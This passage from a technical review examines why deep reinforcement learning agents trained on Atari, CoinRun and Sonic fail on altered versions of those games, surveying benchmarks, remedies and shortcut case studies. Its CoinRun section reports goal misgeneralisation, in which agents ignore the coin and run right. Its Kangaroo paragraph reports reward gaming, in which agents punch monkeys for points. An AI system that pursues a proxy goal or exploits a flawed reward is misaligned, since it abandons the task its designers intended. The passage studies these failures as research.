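Farebrother and colleagues next tried two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights. Training with both raised the Freeway scores on three unfamiliar versions from 15.8 to 20.6, from 0.2 to 5.8 and from 0.1 to 4.4. The last two scores are higher than those of agents trained from scratch on those versions, which rarely reached the far side of the road and so had little success to learn from. The score of an agent trained on the target version is therefore not always an upper limit on what an agent could score there.

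Gains were smaller or uncertain in games other than Freeway. Scores rose in all three Space Invaders variations, but with large differences between runs, and fell from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout. A search on Freeway had set the strength of the two remedies, which may partly explain why they worked best in that game.

Regularisation helped more when the agent could practise the variation. Farebrother and colleagues took networks trained on the default game and trained them on the variation for another 50 million frames, which is called fine-tuning.

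| Variation | From scratch, 50 million frames | From scratch, 100 million | Fine-tuned | Regularised, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster traffic | 4.8 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| HERO, from level 5 | 1,425 | 5,027 | 497 | 4,105 |
| HERO, from a later level | 326 | 324 | 93 | 211 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 67.6 | 55.2 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 754 | 980 | 926 | 1,034 |

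The fairest comparison is with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, because the fine-tuned agents have also played that many in total. The regularised agents did better in Freeway, Breakout and Space Invaders, but not in HERO. Farebrother and colleagues warn that in Freeway the pretrained network may help mainly by biasing the agent towards moving up, so it finds the rare rewards sooner.

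An agent can thus have learned something useful about a game and still play a slightly different version badly at first. This may explain why studies seem to disagree about how different the console's variations are. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that changing the mode makes only slight alterations, such as to the colour or shape of objects, and stays close to the training conditions. Its agents could learn from the new mode before the final test, whereas Farebrother and colleagues' zero-shot scores come from agents that had no such opportunity.

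### Making the games easier

In Farebrother and colleagues' test, the console's variations were mostly harder than the default games, so lower scores were partly to be expected. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for a test without this ambiguity in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They argue that most earlier robustness tests made tasks more complicated, and that people also struggle with such changes. They therefore concentrated on simplifications, which should not trouble a player who understands the game.

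HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Its main test used simplified versions of 17 games. The paper gives the number of selected variations as 30 in one place but lists 32 in another. Standard agents trained only on the original games, then played the simplified versions without further learning. The team also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of pixels.

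The agents scored lower on many versions that should have been easier. They struggled to cross the road in Freeway when no cars were moving, and they missed the ball in Pong when the opponent was easier to beat. IMPALA, one of the stronger agents tested, lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 games.

Averaged over the games, though, IMPALA still scored above the human reference after the changes. The two results are compatible because an agent can start from a very high score. An agent that scores 6 on the human-normalised scale and loses 60% still has 2.4, more than twice the human reference. The comparison in the paper's title is about how players respond to a change, and the average is a poor measure of that. A person who goes from 1 to 1.2 has coped with the change better than this agent, despite scoring half as much.

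A percentage drop in score is also harder to interpret when the change removes ways of earning points. If a variation of a shooting game has fewer enemies, even a perfect player may score less. Human scores on the same variation help rule out this explanation by showing whether a player who adapts can still earn the points.

### The human players

Delfosse and colleagues recruited people to play 15 of the games. The players had time to practise the original version before playing the simplified one. Their scores clearly rose in most of the games but fell in Ms. Pac-Man and in Bank Heist, where the player robs banks in a maze while avoiding the police.

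According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the analysis covers 128 of them. The main text gives 134 participants without explaining the difference, and no later version of the paper resolves it. Six people are unlikely to reverse a result that appears in most of the games, but they matter more in the results for any single game, because only some of the participants played each one.

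Human scores fell in the two exceptions, so those changes were not clear simplifications, and an agent that also did worse on them hasn't shown any special weakness. In the games where people improved, the simplified version was playable and the points were available, so the agents' losses there need another explanation.

However, the study gave people an advantage over the agents by describing the modification on an information page before they played. Someone who has read that the cars will stand still can start the game already planning to walk straight across. The network has to work out the change from pixels, with its weights fixed. People also keep learning while they play, so some of their improvement may reflect more practice.

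Human players also began the study with knowledge that the agents lacked. Anyone who has crossed a street knows that a road without traffic is safe, and most adults can guess what a ladder or a ball will do. DQN and IMPALA begin with random weights and learn about the objects in Freeway only from playing it. People would also do badly if the game's familiar pictures became meaningless blobs and they had no time to adjust.

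These advantages help to explain how people adapt, but the agents' failure still matters to an engineer who needs a program to cope with small changes, even if the program failed because it had no relevant experience. The advantages do weaken a comparison of how well people and agents learn from the same information, because the two groups had very different information.

An agent that can keep learning may still adapt slowly. In Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway test with faster traffic, the ordinary DQN averaged only 2.9 points after 10 million frames of fine-tuning, or about 46 hours of play, and needed many more hours to reach 22.5. A fairer experiment would not tell people about the modification and would let the agents learn during the test. These results suggest, however, that DQN would need far longer to adapt than a person has in a practice session.

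### Does a lower score on an easier game reveal a shortcut?

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but aren't the reason it is right. If an agent relies on such a cue, removing it will worsen the agent's performance even when the change makes the game easier. The results fit that prediction.

Another explanation fits many of these results equally well. In ordinary Freeway, every stack of four images shows traffic in motion. Stopping the cars makes the game easy for a person, but it gives the network a kind of input it never received in training, and its training doesn't determine how it will respond. The network may have learned to respond to traffic, as a good player should, and still behave badly when the traffic looks unlike anything it has seen.

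The two explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that depends on a shortcut should keep playing well after other visible changes, as long as the cue it relies on is still there. If the network is sensitive to anything unfamiliar, irrelevant changes should make it play worse too.

Some later evidence suggests that agents are sensitive to changes in general. *JAXtari* reports that replacing the pictures of objects, while preserving how the game plays, made agents that learn from pixels fail in several games. It also reports that small differences in implementation prevent an agent trained in one simulator from playing directly in another, even when the second is a close copy of the same game. A close copy contains the same broad cues, so the loss of a shortcut does not obviously explain that failure.

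The epistemic argument may explain why both problems arise. In the original Freeway, "go up when there is a gap in the traffic" and "go up when the cars form this familiar pattern" may earn the same score, so the agent may learn a mixture of the two.

Further comparisons can separate the possible causes of a lower score:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train another agent on the changed game | The changed game offers fewer points or is hard to learn |
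| Let people play it without a description | The game became harder for anyone who meets it unprepared |
| Make an equally visible change that spares the suspected cue | Any unfamiliar picture lowers the score |
| Change only the suspected cue | The agent relies on that cue |

*HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the software, includes the first comparison for some of its variations. Its agents could learn the changed games, so those versions were playable. This makes the losses of agents trained on the originals more informative, though it doesn't show what those agents had relied on.

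The aggregate results show at most that high scores on the original games did not carry over to versions that people found easier. An average over many games can't show whether a particular agent used a particular shortcut. *JAXtari* partly agrees, warning that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes scores hard to compare. It recommends reporting visual changes, rule changes, reward changes and simplifications separately.

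### Rewriting the games

The JAXtari software now covers more than 45 games. The developers rebuilt each one by hand to run on a graphics processor. To check each copy, they used one language model to extract rules from the manuals and documentation and a second to compare the new code with those rules. People then played the copy alongside the original, and finally the developers compared how agents learned in the two versions.

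The copies are not exact and may differ slightly from the originals in timing, collisions and random events. The software lacks the console's own modes and difficulties, but it allows a much wider choice of edits. An experimenter can move a ladder, change the force of gravity, turn a bonus into a penalty or subtract points for punching. Edits can also act after every step, for instance to hide or move an object.

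For the main robustness test, the team trained PPO on the ordinary versions of 15 games, with three runs per game, and tested it on the modified versions without further training. They summarised the results with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of extreme values. Performance fell in most of the modified games and rarely improved. It fell even when the modifications simplified the game, as it had in 2025.

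This is a useful replication because the developers could check and edit the code directly. It is less independent than a test by another laboratory, since several people worked on both projects, and it covers only one learning algorithm. The wider range of modifications also makes the average harder to interpret, because some of them change what the agent ought to do. For example, if a bonus becomes a penalty, an agent that keeps collecting it may be doing exactly what it was trained to do.

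### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

If unfamiliar pictures cause part of the problem, one remedy is to give the agent a description that changes less than the picture does, such as a list of the positions of the chicken and each car. Repainting the cars would then leave the agent's input unchanged.

Delfosse and colleagues' 2025 tests included an agent of this type that chose its actions with a decision tree, a series of simple checks such as whether one object is to the left of another. Its performance fell by about 20% overall on the simplified games. IMPALA's fell by much more in most games, but the agents differed in both their input and how they chose actions, so this result alone can't show how much of the benefit came from the objects. A smaller percentage loss also doesn't mean that the tree scored more points.

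The idea predates HackAtari. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues tested transfer between variations of Breakout, such as one with the paddle in a different position. Their method learned cause-and-effect rules about objects and transferred better than a standard deep network trained on screen images. Here too, the two systems differed in both their input and their learning method.

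Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the standard network and changed its input. For each type of object, the network receives a separate grid of zeros and ones with the same layout as the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, one grid could mark where the ghosts are and another where the player is. The network can still use its usual image-processing layers because the grids preserve the objects' positions on the screen.

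In their Atari tests, these grids substantially improved zero-shot robustness to controlled changes while keeping scores on the original games competitive. Adding the grids to the ordinary pixels also improved robustness and sped up learning compared with using pixels alone. This is better evidence for the value of object information than a comparison between a decision tree and IMPALA, because the learner can stay much the same.

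The benefit of object grids depends on finding the objects correctly. Earlier Atari tools read object positions from the console's memory, so repainting a car couldn't affect those positions. A robot would have to find objects in a camera image, where a change of colour or lighting might cause the failure that the grids are meant to prevent.

Object grids also discard details, and Blüml and colleagues describe a trade-off between a simple description and a faithful one. If a ghost's colour shows that it is safe to chase, a grid that marks only "ghost" omits something the player needs. Lists of objects can instead add information. JAXtari can supply positions and also speeds, which a single screen leaves out. An improvement in score could then come from better visibility, a more stable description, or both.

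An agent given a perfect list of objects can still learn to rely on the wrong one. In training, an object's position may predict the right action only because that object usually moves with the one that matters. Clear labels make this mistake easier for a person to find.

### Training on more than one version

An experimenter can show the agent some of the changes during training, instead of looking for a description of the screen that stays the same across them. If the cars in Freeway come in many colours and speeds, a rule tied to one colour or traffic pattern will score fewer points than a rule based on the gaps between cars, which gives the agent an incentive to learn the second rule.

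In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues trained IMPALA on several variations of the same game, using the console's own modes and difficulties. They then tested and fine-tuned it on variations it had not seen. They held total initial training fixed, so an agent trained on more variations had less practice on each.

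Agents trained on more variations of a game generalised better. They could still have an advantage after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, which is ample time to learn the new version from scratch, so the benefit of varied early training extended beyond initial performance.

Taiga and colleagues also found that larger networks became important as the number of training variations grew, and that the small networks long popular for single Atari games were not enough. The Procgen experiments gave a similar result with generated levels, although agents in Procgen face new layouts, while those in Taiga and colleagues' experiments face new speeds, pictures or rules.

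The console's settings give fewer than nine combinations per game, which leaves little to train on once the experimenter holds some out for testing. Procgen agents, by comparison, often needed hundreds or thousands of levels. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) works within this limit by treating four versions of each of five games as a sequence of tasks. It trains an agent from scratch on the first version, then measures how well different methods carry the agent's knowledge over to the other three.

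Editing a game's memory or rewriting the game can produce many more versions. *HackAtari* found that agents could train on its variations and proposed using some of them as a curriculum, starting with easier versions. In JAXtari, experimenters can combine modifications. Ten compatible modifications, each either on or off, would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a game, though many would be very similar.

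JAXtari is fast enough to make training on modified games practical, running at least a million steps a second across its 15 benchmark games. On one graphics processor, PPO can complete 100 million steps in under an hour from pixels, or in less than 17 minutes from lists of objects. The developers propose varying pictures and rules throughout training so that agents rely less on shortcuts. But their main robustness results come from agents trained on the unmodified games, so those results don't show how well this works.

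Researchers who alter a game after training would have to choose the test versions carefully. Suppose an agent trains with red cars at normal speed and blue cars at high speed, then faces red cars at high speed. It has already met both features, and only the combination is new. Stopping the traffic would be a harder test if the cars had always moved in training. An agent could pass the first test by combining familiar variations and still fail the second, even after training on a thousand versions.

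## Case studies of which cue an agent relied on

A low score on an altered game doesn't show which cue the agent had relied on. To find out, an experimenter has to suspect a particular cue, break its link with the right action, and change as little else as possible. Researchers have done this for the opponent's paddle in Pong, the coin's position in CoinRun and the scoreboard in Sonic.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

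The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the paddle follows the ball by recording the heights of both every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. The correlation was 0.996, so a player could infer the ball's height almost exactly from the opponent's paddle alone.

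In Pong, one agent chose its actions using the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This could be discovered because the agent uses a decision tree, which people can read. It could not be seen from the score, since the agent averaged 17.2 out of a possible 21.

The ball flickers on the screen in Atari Pong, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this makes the opponent's paddle a more dependable guide. If so, missing information would have encouraged the agent to rely on the paddle. But *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same reliance on the opponent without flicker, in a custom version of Pong that gives the agent the ball's position and velocity as numbers at every step.

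Two altered versions of the game test the suspicion. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The experimenters hold it still by overwriting its vertical position in memory.

In NoEnemy, agents that had learned ordinary Pong from pixels fell to the level of random play. That result is ambiguous because removing a paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar. LazyEnemy is the better test because all three moving objects stay on the screen and look the same as before. The table gives scores from the 2025 tests by Delfosse and colleagues of agents trained only on the ordinary game. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN are later variants of DQN.

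| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A score of −15 means losing by about 21 points to 6. A PPO agent trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1 in the earlier *HackAtari* experiments, so the altered game's difficulty doesn't explain the loss. In the same experiments, a few human players scored −13.7 and −12.2 on the two versions, so freezing the opponent made little difference to them.

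If an agent copies the opponent's paddle, it should wait at the height from which the opponent hit the ball and miss whenever the shot was angled. The scores fit this, but they don't record where the agent's paddle went. The agents had also hardly ever seen a motionless opponent facing an angled shot, so unfamiliarity could have affected the scores too. The evidence that the pixel-based agents copy the paddle is therefore strong but indirect, whereas anyone can read the decision tree's rule.

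When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, the new agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The original agent could therefore have learned a rule that did not rely on the opponent without losing points, but training did not favor that rule because both rules won. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that listing the objects had not removed the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball.

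IMPALA is the exception in the table, losing only three points, which is within measurement uncertainty. It started from a lower score and differs from the other agents in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show why its loss was smaller.

### The coin in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, against a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

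Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly. Most of the Pong agents are hard to classify, because a paddle that misses the ball looks much the same in either case.

How often an agent collects the coin is a poor guide to what it has learned to pursue, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same failure, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper plausibly attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since it ran straight past coins it could have taken.

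The agent might have been following the rule "run right" or heading for the end wall. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so it was following a direction.

The critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future return, had learned to use a different cue. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the passable-wall test, the estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had gone through. The critic was using the wall while another part of the agent was using the direction, so there may be no single cue that the agent relied on.

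Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. They compare two explanations of it:

*p*_agt(τ) = the probability of τ, averaged over possible goals the agent might be pursuing,

*p*_dev(τ) = the probability of τ, averaged over possible policies with no goal assumed.

A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low and *p*_agt is the larger of the two probabilities. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. Nobody can do this calculation for a full video game, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on watching where the agent goes.

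### What random levels leave unchanged

CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, enemies and scenery, but always places the coin at the far right. "Run right" and "get the coin" therefore earn the same reward on every level, and training on more levels wouldn't favour either rule. Randomisation removes only the correlations that the generator breaks, and testing on held-out seeds can't show whether an agent relies on the others, because those levels come from the same generator.

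Surprisingly little variation in coin placement fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to reach coins placed anywhere.

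The 2% figure is striking because an agent loses so little by ignoring the coin. An agent that runs right misses about four in ten randomly placed coins, so if 2% of levels have one, it loses about 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% of the coins on offer. The true loss during training is probably higher, because Cobbe and colleagues designed the game so that a level ends only when the player dies, takes the coin or has used 1,000 steps. An agent that has run past the coin may spend the remaining steps at the wall, earning nothing.

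Agents needed more variation in the goal's position in mazes than in CoinRun before they stopped relying on its location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and in tests the agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because going to the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the region is small, whereas a CoinRun agent that misses a coin near the start of a level ends up far past it.

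Sometimes training doesn't settle what the right behaviour is. In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. It had evidently learned to rely more on colour than on shape, though either choice was consistent with its training.

A badly chosen reward can produce similar-looking behaviour for a different reason. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total. An agent that stays there and punches is doing what its reward favours, whereas the CoinRun agent learned unintended behaviour even though its reward was correct.

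### Scoreboards and scenery

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut unrelated to the objects in play. They trained agents on the Sonic benchmark, rewarding them for moving forward through the level. Heat maps of the agents' attention highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. In a nearly predictable game, an agent can use the timer to infer roughly how far through the level it should be, and so which move comes next.

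Song and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, with no enemies or gaps visible. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training their agents. Second, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during ordinary training and measured the reward on the held-out levels.

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered |
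|---|---|---|
| DQN network | 1,052 | 1,141 |
| IMPALA network | 1,130 | 1,250 |

Hiding the scoreboard behind a black rectangle removed information but improved the agents' performance on new levels by about 8% and 11%. These gains were two to three times the variation between runs, which was 40, but they were still modest, so the scoreboard was at most one cause of poor generalisation. The heat maps also highlighted clouds and background textures. These move backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so they also track progress, and they remain visible when the scoreboard is covered.

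The name "observational overfitting" refers to cases where the rules of the game stay the same and only its appearance changes from level to level. A small example, simplified from Song and colleagues' analysis, shows why training doesn't prevent it. Suppose the right action is simply *x*, a number the screen displays. In the training level, a piece of scenery displays a second number *y* that always equals *x*. Then the rule

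action = α*x* + (1 − α)*y*

is perfect for every value of α. Now take a new level where *y* = −*x*. The action becomes (2α − 1)*x*, which is right only if α = 1. At α = 0.5, the agent does nothing at all.

In their own version, 100 numbers meant the same thing in every level and 1,000 changed meaning between levels. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of how many numbers changed meaning. Wider and deeper networks had smaller gaps, as in CoinRun and Procgen.

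The displayed score can also affect how an agent plays Atari games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used a rewritten version of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, that let them change the displayed score and nothing else. They froze it, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. A person playing would barely notice these changes, but each one altered how many points the agent went on to earn, often because it died early. The irregular changes clearly hurt it.

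### Can a frame stack supply a shortcut?

Stacked frames are meant to show motion, but they also show what the agent has just done. If the agent's paddle is higher in the newest frame than in the previous one, its last action was probably "up".

This could mislead a network that learns by imitation. Suppose a skilled player changes direction once in every ten decisions. Repeating the previous action would predict 90% of the player's actions without reference to the ball, but it would miss every change of direction, and those decisions win or lose the point. Reinforcement learning gives some protection because the reward depends on what happens in the game, and a paddle that never changes direction loses. The agent could still rely partly on its last action, since an agent that plays consistently usually repeats it.

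An experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) is close to the imitation case. The researchers added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, whose brightness encoded the action that an expert agent was most likely to choose, and trained networks to predict the expert's choices. In all three games tested, heat maps differed clearly between these networks and control networks given random hints. So imitators do use an action cue when the screen contains one. But these hints were artificial, and they encoded the current action, not the previous one.

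The other cases in this section don't isolate the frame stack either. The Pong shortcut appears in agents that receive velocities as numbers, and Procgen agents normally see one image at a time. A direct test would keep the newest frame unchanged and redraw the agent's paddle in the older ones, so that it appears to have come from below instead of above. If the ball's path is unchanged, the agent's choice should hardly change. With sticky actions, a slight response would be reasonable, because the environment sometimes repeats the previous action.

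### What heat maps can and cannot reveal

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Other methods use gradients or paint over whole objects.

In Pong, the maps mark the ball and both paddles. This looks like the attention of a player who is tracking the ball and aiming it past the opponent, and the same agents couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden. A map shows that an object matters but not how the agent uses it. Imagine an agent that moves up when this number is positive and down when it is negative:

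(opponent's height − own height) + 0.2 × (ball's height − own height).

When the agent's paddle is at 50 and the ball and opponent are both at 80, the sum is 30 + 6 = 36, and the agent correctly moves up. If the opponent is frozen at 20, the sum becomes −30 + 6 = −24, and the agent moves away from the ball. All three objects affect the sum, so all three light up on a saliency map. They would also light up for a sound agent with the two weights swapped. Only their relative brightness would differ, and that also depends on how the map was made.

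In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims that researchers had made about agents using saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested some explanations by changing the game. According to a well-known one, Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map of their agent lit up around a tunnel. When they mirrored the wall or shifted it sideways, the bright area did not follow the tunnel as this explanation predicts. This is evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, though an agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

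In Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the saliency maps, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. Nearby enemies had seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent was watching for danger. When the displayed score was replaced with a false one, the score display stayed about as bright whether or not the change hurt the agent's play.

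Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Song and colleagues used a map this way in their work on Sonic, where it led them to suspect that the agent relied on the scoreboard, and they tested this by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reached a similar view by studying networks trained to predict an Atari game's rewards. The maps showed which changes to the picture would alter the predictions, but not whether an agent following those predictions would still play well in the altered game.

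*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how an agent's attention shifts during training, which gives numbers to compare instead of individual maps. It also cites a 2021 finding that PPO agents' attention in Atari games shifted towards where people look, and that this shift was associated with better play. But people playing Pong also look at the ball and the paddles, so comparing the agents' attention with human gaze wouldn't have revealed which ones were copying the opponent.

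Nobody knows the true reasons for a network's choice, so there is nothing to check a map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that the 2017 researchers could verify their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. They propose practising on a machine whose workings are fully known, and have rebuilt the Atari console so that gradient-based methods can run through it. Their version matches the memory and picture of a reference emulator exactly in all 64 games it supports. A researcher can use such a method to identify which input moved an object on the screen, then compare the result with the actual mechanism. So far they have demonstrated this for the path from joystick to screen. This tests explanations of the console but does not reveal how a trained network playing on it makes its choices.

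### How far a single case reaches

The LazyEnemy case is enough to show that a score of 19 in Pong doesn't prove an agent follows the ball. It is much weaker evidence of how common such shortcuts are, because researchers looked where they already suspected a problem, and an opponent that mirrors the ball is an unusually good cue. IMPALA's result shows that not every agent relies on even this cue.

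Passing LazyEnemy also shows only that IMPALA can do without a moving opponent while the ball approaches. It may still depend on some other regularity that LazyEnemy leaves unchanged. Its scores in other altered games vary just as much. In the 2025 tests by Delfosse and colleagues, it kept nearly all its points in Boxing when the two boxers switched positions (94 before and after), but lost all of them when its own boxer turned red.
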